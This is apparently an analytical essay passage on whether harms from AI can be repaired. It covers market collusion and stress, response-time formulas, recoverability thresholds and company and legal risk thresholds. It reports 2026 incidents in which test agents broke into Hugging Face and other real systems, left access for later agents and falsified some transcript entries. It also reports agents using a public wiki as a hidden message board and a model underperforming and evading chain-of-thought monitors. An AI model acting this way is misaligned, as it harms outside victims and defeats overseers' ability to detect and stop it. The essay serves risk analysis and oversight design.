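Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that there can be no collusion without agreement or intent. This is a fair objection to the word "collusion", but the behaviour costs investors the same amount whatever it is called. If there was no agreement between the algorithms, the harm may also be harder to repair, because competition law usually punishes agreements and a regulator may have nobody to fine.

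### Models that profit from a crisis

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that a trading model might learn that it earns more when markets are under stress, and then act to make stress more likely. The model might also manipulate a market or collude without its managers intending or noticing it.

A small push could set off a large fall in prices, partly because some investors buy shares with borrowed money. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of shares and borrowed $80 million to buy them. If prices fall by 10%, its own stake halves from $20 million to $10 million. To restore its original ratio of debt to its own money, it must sell $40 million of shares and repay debt, which pushes prices down further. An AI model that had bet on a fall could therefore profit from starting one. In July 2026 the Bank of England reported that the use of leverage, which includes this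 kind of borrowing, had increased substantially in equity markets.

The 2025 warning was about a possible future. At the time, trading models that act on their own didn't appear to be in widespread use, and trading firms largely kept a person involved in running their more advanced models. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the Bank was simulating herding (many traders making the same move at once) and studying how AI agents might affect trading.

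Learning algorithms don't always make markets less stable. In Yang's simulations of speculators who can attack a currency, Q-learning programs attacked less often and so set off fewer crises. This fits the caution that Dou and colleagues observed.

Language models may behave differently again. In a 2025 experiment, Thomas Henning, Colin Camerer and colleagues had them trade in a type of laboratory market where people often create price bubbles. The models mostly kept prices close to the asset's true value, but their strategies varied less than people's do. In a simulated stock market that Alejandro Lopez-Lira built the same year, models followed whatever strategy he gave them, and bubbles did appear. The instructions may therefore matter as much as the model. Both studies used models that are now old.

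A market is weaker when its traders behave alike, even if each of them is sensible. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that a market can produce good prices even when individual traders judge badly, as long as their errors are independent and cancel out. Traders who use the same model may all make the same error.

None of this evidence documents an AI manipulating a large market on its own. AI apparently produced the Pentagon image, but people spread it, and the effect was tiny. The lack of a documented case is more reassuring about crashes, which everyone would notice, than about collusion, which may leave no obvious trace.

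### Whether repair can replace prevention

A firm limit on the total value of Knight's orders could have stopped the faulty program within minutes. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, try to prove that for some harms only such preventive controls work. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity, and they call the paper preliminary. They adapt a formula that banks use for bad loans:

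expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

The probability builds up over an agent's steps, just as a yearly risk of ruin does over decades. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action is 9.5% over 100 steps and 18.1% over 200. (Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling the steps more than doubles the probability, but their formula gives slightly less than double.)

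Severity is the size of the damage multiplied by the share that people fail to repair. If people detect 80% of harmful actions in time and can repair 90% of the damage from those, 28% of the total damage remains. Reach is how many accounts, systems or dollars an action can affect. Suppose an agent has a 9.5% chance of taking a harmful action over 100 steps, and that action could do $1,000 of damage to each of 10,000 accounts. The expected harm after repairs is about $270,000.

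Multiplying averages in this way can be misleading, because an attacker may simultaneously make harmful actions more likely, hide them and widen their reach. In one of the paper's simulations, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the result of multiplying the averages, though this figure, like all the paper's numbers, is illustrative.

Nagaraj and Lee's main result is that when some actions are irreversible, review and reversal may not be enough to keep a firm's losses within its limit. They measure the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. Suppose an irreversible action costs at least $50,000 and happens in about 0.59% of cases. Those cases make up roughly 59% of the worst 1%, so the average loss there is at least $29,700. If the firm can tolerate an average of only $2,500, no amount of review or reversal is enough, and it has to make the action impossible, or nearly so. In the paper's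 example, the cheapest solution blocks about 99% of such actions in advance.

The result assumes that review can't stop an irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if reviewers can block some of these actions, the minimum loss shrinks in proportion. In the example, it would fall below $2,500 if reviewers blocked about 92% of them. The paper also simulates larger losses, which average about $148,000 in the worst 1% of cases, and reviewers would have to block more than 98% of the actions to get below the same threshold. Review could therefore replace prevention, but only if it were extremely reliable.

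The paper counts mandatory settlement delays and confirmation steps as prevention, because they change what an agent can do. But a settlement delay helps only if somebody reviews the trade before it settles. Many people who favour repair would support such delays too, so under this definition their disagreement with the paper is smaller than it first appears.

Nagaraj and Lee also argue that a financial reserve is no use against irreversible harm. This is too strong for their own example, in which a firm's agent sends a final payment of $50,000 to the wrong person. The firm can't recall the payment, but it can compensate the customer from its reserves. The argument is much stronger for losses that money can't compensate for, or that exceed what anyone could pay.

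The paper's point about shared models is more convincing. In one simulation, a single agent needs a financial buffer of $2,245. With 256 agents that fail independently, each needs only $153, because they rarely fail together. If all 256 use the same underlying model, each needs $782, however good each agent looks on its own. Using different models helps, but agents that copy one another more under stress can still fail together. For trading, the paper suggests limiting the total orders that AI agents may place, a limit that no single firm could enforce.

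### Where repair ends

Suppose traders exchange $100 billion of shares a day, and collusion makes each trade 0.01% more expensive for ordinary investors. They would lose $10 million a day, or about $2.5 billion a year, without a noticeable crash. The harm could in principle be repaired, but only once somebody detected it. If regulators discovered it after five years, they could look up every trade but would have to estimate what its price should have been, and some victims would have died or closed their accounts.

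A false rumour that a bank is insolvent can make it insolvent by starting a run. Suppose a bank owes depositors $90 million and has assets worth $100 million, but would get only $85 million if it sold them all immediately. The bank is sound, but if a forged report persuades everyone to withdraw, it has to sell and ends up $5 million short. Exposing the forgery afterwards doesn't bring back the money. A central bank can prevent this by lending against the assets if it acts fast enough. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day and asked for about $100 billion more the next morning, when regulators closed it.

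The run on Silicon Valley Bank had a real cause, which was the bank's large losses on bonds. Lending can't repair insolvency, since a loan adds as much to what a bank owes as to what it has, so somebody has to take the loss. The US government protected all of the bank's depositors, while the bank's shareholders lost almost everything. Knight Capital survived because its loss was small enough for a few investors to cover over a weekend.

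Confidence is the hardest thing to restore, because every other repair depends on it. The Associated Press hoax ended quickly because traders believed the denials. If forgers can fake a denial as convincingly and easily as a hoax, traders may not know which statement to believe, and the cautious choice will often be to sell. A central bank could face the same problem if customers saw a video of its governor promising to support their bank but had good reason to wonder whether the video was real.

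## Whether people notice and stop harmful AI in time

When US share prices fall by 7%, exchanges halt trading automatically, so nobody has to spot the fall and then decide what to do about it. With a harmful AI system, people usually have to do both. They succeed only if

*N* + *D* + *S* < *H*

where *N* is the time they take to notice the harmful activity, *D* the time they take to decide to stop it, *S* the time they need to stop it, and *H* the time from its start until the harm becomes irreversible.

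Suppose an AI agent starts deleting a firm's customer files by mistake, and the firm keeps each backup for seven days. If staff notice after five days, take a day to decide what to do and need half a day to shut the agent down, they finish after six and a half days and can still restore everything. If they also have to wait a day for a manager to approve the shutdown, they finish after seven and a half days, and some files are permanently lost.

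One incident can cause several harms, some of which must be stopped sooner than others, so people can be too late to prevent one harm but still prevent a worse one. If the agent also sent the files to strangers, the loss of privacy was immediately irreversible, and even a shutdown on the same day would have been too late to prevent it.

### What uses up the time

People take longest to notice harmful AI activity when nobody watches the system as it runs, or when the activity looks like ordinary work. For example, an AI agent that attacks a real company leaves much the same records as one that attacks a practice target in a cybersecurity test.

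Agents can also falsify their records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the attack on Hugging Face for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked contained false entries. All the falsifications they saw were small, but a monitor that read only the transcripts would have missed what the agents really did at those points. The investigators also had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

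Deciding takes longer when an alert is ambiguous or stopping is expensive. Suppose one alert in 50 is real, and stopping promptly for a real one would prevent $5 million of damage. Stopping for every alert would then prevent an average of $100,000 of damage per alert. That justifies halting a test that would cost $20,000 to repeat, but not a payment system if an outage would cost $50 million. Staff at the payment system would have to investigate first, which takes time.

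Stopping an AI agent takes longer when it runs on many machines or has created accounts and programs that keep working without it. If it has broken into another organisation's systems, somebody also has to warn that organisation, which may need to change its passwords even after the agent is shut down.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report on the incident makes it possible to see where the time went:

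| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a cybersecurity test and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brings down an internal server. Staff discover that agents had taken control of it, and take it offline |
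| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own agents probably attacked Hugging Face |

OpenAI's monitoring detected the agents two weeks before the break-in, so the delay was mostly in deciding what to do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says that in early July, its incident-response leaders didn't know about the agents' message board or understand the significance of the messages. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

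This weakens the argument that people will have an opportunity to intervene at each of several checkpoints. The three warnings before the break-in weren't independent, because people who believe that a test is safely contained tend to explain each new oddity in the same way. If staff had had an independent 50% chance of stopping the tests for good at each warning, the chance of failing all three times would have been only one in eight.

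Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords and keys. With AI's help it analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it says would usually take days. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week. The attack had spread over a weekend, which suggests the old alerts weren't fast enough.

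OpenAI learned almost by accident that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later its investigators found Hugging Face passwords in files its agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, because the attackers had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

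The damage was limited. According to Hugging Face's own summary, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected to the test they were trying to pass. They also copied four private collections of Hugging Face's code. Hugging Face could replace its machines and passwords, but nobody can be sure of restoring secrecy, because the agents moved some private data through public pages.

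It isn't clear that anyone at OpenAI ended the attack. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Activity declined after many of their runs ended on 12 July, for reasons that the investigators couldn't establish. Hugging Face was also working to remove the agents. OpenAI began stopping the tests six days after the break-in ended.

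Even after the alert on 19 July, which came at 12:03 UTC, staff didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents inside OpenAI's own systems read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets and created a new administrator account, which staff deleted after midnight. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents had gone from running code on one machine to controlling parts of several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. A response within half a day, which may be quick by human standards, can be too slow against agents like these.

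The delay in identifying the source also created a risk. Schneier thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had belonged to a Chinese company. For a week after the attack began, nobody could have ruled out that it did. A government that retaliated against the wrong country might have done far more damage than the agents.

### Breaches that came to light weeks or months later

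In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was supposed to collect public health data entered a private Australian government portal containing statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline from government documents released in November. In Australian time, the agent got in on 19 June and OpenAI emailed the government on 10 September, 83 days later. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, so it took up to 54 days to notice the breach and then at least 29 days to tell the government.

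The email went to a general public inbox. Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week earlier, when the government still hadn't formally heard of the breach, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney in October. He said staff had treated the breach as a technical problem and wanted to discuss it with their technical counterparts.

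The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach minor but criticised OpenAI for taking too long to disclose it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Both judgements seem right. The data were general and not sensitive, so there was little to repair. But if the agent had copied patients' records, those patients would have gone 83 days without a chance to protect themselves against fraud or blackmail.

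Anthropic found its breaches only because it looked for them. After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner meant that they did. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs, and notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

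In the most serious case, a model took passwords and gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, a public library from which programmers download software. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically after about an hour, which was one of the fastest interventions in any of the incidents. By then the program had run on 15 real systems, and the model had used passwords stolen from a security company to get further into that company's network.

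In the third case, an experimental Claude model stopped its attack by itself after concluding that the target was real. An older model, Opus 4.7, had also recognised that it was attacking a real company but carried on. If future models reliably stopped, people wouldn't need to notice and react in time. Anthropic cautions that the three cases weren't a controlled comparison and says that even the newest model went further than it should have.

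Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reacted much faster. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test with several companies' models. In ten of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the test system and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

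AISI found no resulting harm, and it worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left on the platform. It admits that the alert came from general security monitoring after the event, because it had no system for watching the test as it ran. In several cases, it says, the agents nearly succeeded and only human vigilance stopped them. AISI took an hour to stop the runs, which is impressive, but it had noticed nothing for the three days before that.

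Outsiders also found agents on DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki that anyone can edit. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used it as a message board for about two months, and that independent researchers attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents. When the site's moderators started deleting the pages in June, the agents tried to continue elsewhere. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI discussed the incident publicly only after Reuters had written about it, and that the company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

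### Why the damage stayed small

These incidents can be read as reassuring, because the damage was modest even though AI agents got into systems they should never have reached. The victims could replace passwords, rebuild machines and delete what the agents had left. The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had switched off some safeguards in their cybersecurity tests to measure what the models could do, and AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. OpenAI and Anthropic say the safeguards on their public products would have detected or blocked this kind of behaviour.

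But the operators were usually slow to find out. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were behind it. The victims in Anthropic's case noticed nothing, and Anthropic discovered the breaches up to three months after they happened. There may be other breaches that nobody has found. Anthropic's head of safeguards did tell the Australian hearing that the company had searched hundreds of millions of records for similar intrusions into Australian government sites and found none.

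I think the damage was small more because of what the agents were trying to do than because of how quickly people responded. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how OpenAI's test was scored, and deleting data wouldn't have helped with that. By 12 July the agents had enough control over parts of Hugging Face's systems to do considerable damage, eight days before OpenAI realised that they were involved. With the same delay, an agent that wanted to destroy something could have caused much more damage, depending on how quickly Hugging Face reacted and whether its backups survived.

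Better monitoring would help. OpenAI claims that the system it now uses to monitor its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, that supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that known methods of control would have prevented the attack. Such a claim is easier to make after the event, though. An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June somebody investigated an alert and let the test continue.

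OpenAI also plans to deal with that problem more directly by having tests stop automatically if staff don't respond to an alert within a short time. As with a trading halt, the system stops unless somebody decides it should continue. False alarms would waste some computing time, but one serious break-in would do more harm to a company than many interrupted tests.

Reporting rules could shorten the delay before victims learn of a breach. The Australian government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare incident, including one for mandatory reports within a fixed period, but hasn't made clear how long that period will be. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, which gives them less reason to wait. Kwon supports mandatory reporting, and told the hearing that OpenAI would now notify victims before it fully understood what had happened.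 He said the company had informed New South Wales of a further intrusion within 48 hours.

### When developers stopped their own systems

OpenAI's first pause, in early July, followed the server failure and lasted about two days, during which OpenAI rebuilt the server and fixed the flaws it had found. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. OpenAI had dealt with one way out of the test environment but not with why agents were looking for one. Finding out why can take much longer, and METR thinks a full investigation of an incident like this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

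The second shutdown went much further. On 20 July OpenAI blocked the cybersecurity test altogether. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work that used the family of experimental models mainly responsible for the attack, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the model involved and others derived from it. It also moved the model's parameters to restricted storage. OpenAI then reviewed each use separately before allowing it to restart with tighter limits on network access and more monitoring, so the shutdown had no single end date.

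Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests within a day of starting its review. It also paused AI training and changed its security procedures, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). PBS reported that Anthropic disabled a new model after a White House security directive.

These cases are good evidence that developers can stop their systems quickly once they decide to, but weaker evidence that they will decide in time, since both companies acted only after agents had broken into somebody else's systems. OpenAI also had relatively little to lose from its July shutdown, because the experimental model wasn't a product and only a small number of employees used it. If a developer withdrew a model that millions of people rely on, it would lose revenue, its customers would lose a service, and competitors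 would gain from both.

### Systems that a developer no longer controls

In all of these incidents, somebody could end an agent's run by shutting down the machines it ran on, but that wasn't always enough. On 29 July, six days after reporting that it had shut the experimental models down, OpenAI found another version still running. To stop an agent completely, people also have to find anything it has left behind that other agents could use. On 19 July, before the shutdown, agents from a different model regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems using material that earlier agents had left. In AISI's tests, an agent left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and used.

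Stopping a harmful AI would be far harder if it could copy itself to other people's computers. Suppose it runs on 1,000 machines and the authorities clear 990 of them. If the remaining ten copies double every day, there will be 1,280 after a week. Removing 99% of the copies would gain the authorities less than a week, unless they used that time to secure the machines the AI could spread to. Anthropic says none of its models copied itself out of the tests. A frontier model also needs a lot of specialised hardware, so it can't run on just any computer, and cloud companies could look for sudden jumps in customers' computer use.

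With an open-weight model, there may be no developer who can stop an attack. Hugging Face at first didn't know whether its attackers were using such a model or a company's hosted one. It still got them out by closing the route they had used and changing its passwords, which it could do without knowing who they were. This is the strongest support for Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for defences outside the model. But those defences have to work at every possible target, while a developer that controls a model can stop all of its copies at once.

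Sienicki and Sienicki warn that an operator may not dare to switch off a system that other people depend on. Regular practice can make the decision easier. A hospital that works without its AI system for a day every few months can cope with switching it off after an ambiguous alert. The 35% of Field's respondents who thought that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly may have been thinking of a system that nobody depends on.

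Once an AI had spread around the world, the remaining options would be drastic. In 2025 Michael Vermeer of RAND, a US research organisation, examined three: disabling electronics with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, shutting down the internet, and releasing other AI programs to find and destroy the escaped one or compete with it for computing power. He doubted that any would work with today's tools and preparation. The first two would also cut off hospitals, banks and the people coordinating the response, so a government would hesitate to use them until it was certain of the danger, when it might be too late.

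The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne have classified the ways humanity could survive the development of extremely powerful AI, which they call "survival stories". In one of them, people survive because they can reliably detect and disable any system that would destroy them. How reliable they need to be depends on how much damage a failure could do. Stopping 99 of every 100 incidents would be an excellent record if people could repair the damage from the one they missed, but far from enough if that one could kill everyone.

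## Where the threshold would lie, and whether there would be warning

People who trust in repair and people who expect it to fail soon could settle much of their dispute if they knew the recoverability threshold, the level of AI capability at which repair stops working. AI companies have set capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Testers can find out in a laboratory whether a model has reached a capability threshold, but nobody can find the recoverability threshold that way, because it also depends on how well people protect their systems, how much they depend on AI and how fast they respond.

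### How the recoverability threshold moves

Suppose an AI agent can break into three hospitals an hour and encrypt their records. A national security centre takes four hours to cut the hospitals' connections, so twelve hospitals lose their records. Repair teams can rebuild five hospitals a week, and a hospital can work on paper for four weeks before it has to close for good. The teams finish the last hospital in the third week, so none of the twelve has to close.

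In general, every hospital survives if

*v* × *T* ≤ *R* × *W*

where *v* is the number of hospitals the agent breaks into per hour, *T* the hours until somebody cuts the connections, *R* the number of hospitals the teams rebuild per week, and *W* the weeks a hospital can work on paper. The recoverability threshold is the highest *v* that satisfies this, which is *R* × *W* ÷ *T*. In the table, the agent's speed is three hospitals an hour throughout:

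| Situation | *R* | *W* | *T* | Threshold (hospitals per hour) | Hospitals that close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Staff stop practising on paper | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| The security centre then halves its response time | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Another emergency then takes away three in five repair teams | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A laboratory test of the agent would give the same result in all four situations. The developer can estimate *v* before releasing a model, but it doesn't know *R*, *W* and *T* for every organisation the model might affect. Hospital managers may know how long their staff can work on paper records, but not what next year's models will be able to do.

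The threshold also differs between harms. A country might be able to restore its hospitals after an attack by any existing model, yet be unable to contain an engineered virus that a weaker model had helped someone make. Asking whether AI has crossed the threshold therefore makes little sense without specifying the harm and who has to recover from it.

### Irreversibility in company policies and laws

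Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a dangerous ability most closely if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to realise in the same form without frontier AI, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last of these five criteria covers harms that people feel immediately and harms that are "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate". Either kind is enough, so an attack that stops a country's payments for a day could meet this criterion even if engineers fully restored them the next morning.

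The criterion helps OpenAI choose which abilities to track, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether hospitals or banks could recover from a particular model's attacks. It also tends to exclude slow harms, which are neither immediate nor clearly beyond remedy. If a tax office gradually loses the ability to work without AI, for example, nobody can easily measure the danger or say when it became severe. OpenAI deals with persuasion outside the framework, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Much of what Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk therefore falls outside the company's main policy on severe harm.

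The European Union has a voluntary code that helps developers show they comply with its AI Act. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is for providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. An appendix lists features that contribute to a risk being systemic, including effects that would be difficult or impossible to reverse. These include damage that people could repair only with extraordinary effort. This criterion is closer to a recoverability threshold than OpenAI's, because it treats the effort of repair as a matter of degree.

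The reporting rules use a stricter term, "irreversible". According to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's general purpose AI code of practice key takeaways*, a developer has two days to report that its model has led to a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Two days is rarely enough to know whether a disruption is irreversible. Change Healthcare needed nine months to restore the last of its services, and on the second day nobody could have been sure that it would succeed. A developer that waits for certainty will usually miss the deadline, so the rule works only if companies report disruptions that might be irreversible.

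American state laws use fixed amounts instead. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act refers to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage or losses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to show how it meets new legal requirements, uses the same figures but counts only deaths, not serious injuries. New York's legislature originally set the threshold in its RAISE Act at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and later amendments brought the act closer to California's. Neither state's definition depends on whether anyone can repair the harm.

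A court can check fixed amounts, but they sort harms by size, which is a poor guide to whether people can repair them. The attack on Change Healthcare cost its owner $3.1 billion, and the company rebuilt the platform. A leak of a million patients' psychiatric notes might kill nobody and destroy no property, but nobody could undo it. Because the limit applies to a "single incident", it also misses harms spread across many incidents. Ten thousand frauds of $200,000 each add up to $2 billion, yet none of them comes near the limit alone. People could also permanently lose control over their institutions without any deaths or property damage.

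The thresholds also vary widely. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that destroyed $50 billion of property and hurt nobody would far exceed California's threshold but not reach OpenAI's, although OpenAI says its other safety work covers many smaller harms.

### What the cybersecurity tests measure

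OpenAI distinguishes two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the "High" level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model at the "Critical" level could create a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

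OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. In August it said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had reached a higher level, Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had on 1 September, about seven months after the company first treated a model as High. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs programs inside Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two more flaws that nobody had known about.

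Experts then directed Astra at a well-defended browser and an operating system. It built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

These results are impressive, but calling Astra Critical still took judgement. OpenAI's definition refers to "many" critical systems, and the published examples are browsers and one operating system rather than power grids or banks. The company presumably reasoned that a model able to break into these could break into many other systems.

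The results mean that attackers with such a model could hit more targets before anyone fixed the flaws. Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, warns that the usual patching timetables may be too slow. In the hospital example, Astra's abilities would raise *v* but not lower *R* or *W*. Defenders could use the same abilities to find flaws first, and OpenAI was reporting the two new V8 flaws to the software's maintainers.

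In April 2026, Britain's AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated company had no staff to stop the attacker or restore systems afterwards, so the test measured only how often an undisturbed attacker succeeds.

AISI's self-replication tests are more relevant to repair, because people can't finish repairing damage while copies of the AI that caused it are still spreading. In 2025 AISI divided self-replication into parts, such as renting computers, stealing a model's parameters and keeping a copy running. The best model at the time could do many of these but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. Newer models are probably better at it. But passing tests of the separate parts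 wouldn't show that a model could do them all while cloud companies and police were looking for it.

### Biology and AI research

Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI's High level for biology covers much the same danger. Its Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat, or that can make one from start to finish without human help. OpenAI expects such a threat could kill millions, "with few available societal safeguards".

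A model's capability level implies more about whether people could repair the harm in biology than in other areas, because nobody can revive the dead and vaccines take time to make and deliver. But the biology tests mostly measure whether a model gives useful instructions or helps with laboratory work. Whether somebody could then make a weapon also depends on skill and materials, and how many people it would kill depends on how quickly health services detected the attack.

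A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for AI research if it is a superhuman AI researcher, or if, for several months, it allows OpenAI to make a generation's worth of progress in about four weeks, a fifth of the time this took in 2024. If METR is right that fully investigating a serious incident can take weeks or months, a new generation could arrive at that pace before anyone understood what had gone wrong with the previous one.

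How close developers are to this is disputed. Anthropic's figure that AI leads 26% of its research is self-reported, and it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). To make it five times as fast, AI would have to do 80% of the work instantly. Researchers can also misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the trial is better evidence that people misjudge their speed than of how the tools affect it today.

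A model might deliberately do badly on any of these tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra underperformed without detection when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. If future models did this without being told to, a low score would no longer show that a model was below a threshold.

### Whether small failures give warning

If AI systems fail in minor ways before they fail catastrophically, people can learn from the minor failures, as Rohin Shah expected. The incidents of summer 2026 are the best evidence for this so far. They did little lasting damage, and developers now know that their agents look for ways out of test environments and sometimes find them.

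A small failure is a useful warning only if people notice it and the next failure has a similar cause. Failures may be getting harder to notice. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. Astra controls this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. In tests, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage.

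OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise breaks fewer rules. In simulated cybersecurity tests based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of cases and Astra in none. This is good evidence because it concerns what the models did. The results of a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks are harder to interpret. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often as by Sol. Astra may have behaved better, but part of the difference could come from misbehaviour that its chain of thought no longer revealed.

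Learning from failures can make the remaining ones harder to see. Suppose developers train 100 versions of a model, 20 of which have a dangerous tendency. A monitor catches 18 of those, and the developers discard them. Only two of the remaining 82 versions are dangerous, so the risk from a randomly chosen version has fallen from 20% to 2.4%. But the monitor can't catch either of those two, so the developers should expect no warning from it if they choose one.

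A warning can also be about the wrong danger. If an agent escapes through a flaw in a server, its developer learns to fix the server and perhaps to watch its agents more closely, but learns little about how a government might become unable to function without AI.

### The argument that safety measures postpone failure

Some philosophers suspect that safety measures could make things worse by preventing exactly these small failures. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, a paper subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first, so it would be kinder to refuse. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

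1. A safety failure will certainly happen. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power one should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. The argument doesn't apply to ordinary safety measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous.

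Recent events give the third premise some support. OpenAI released Astra only after judging the model's safeguards sufficient, so better safeguards did lead to the release of a more powerful model.

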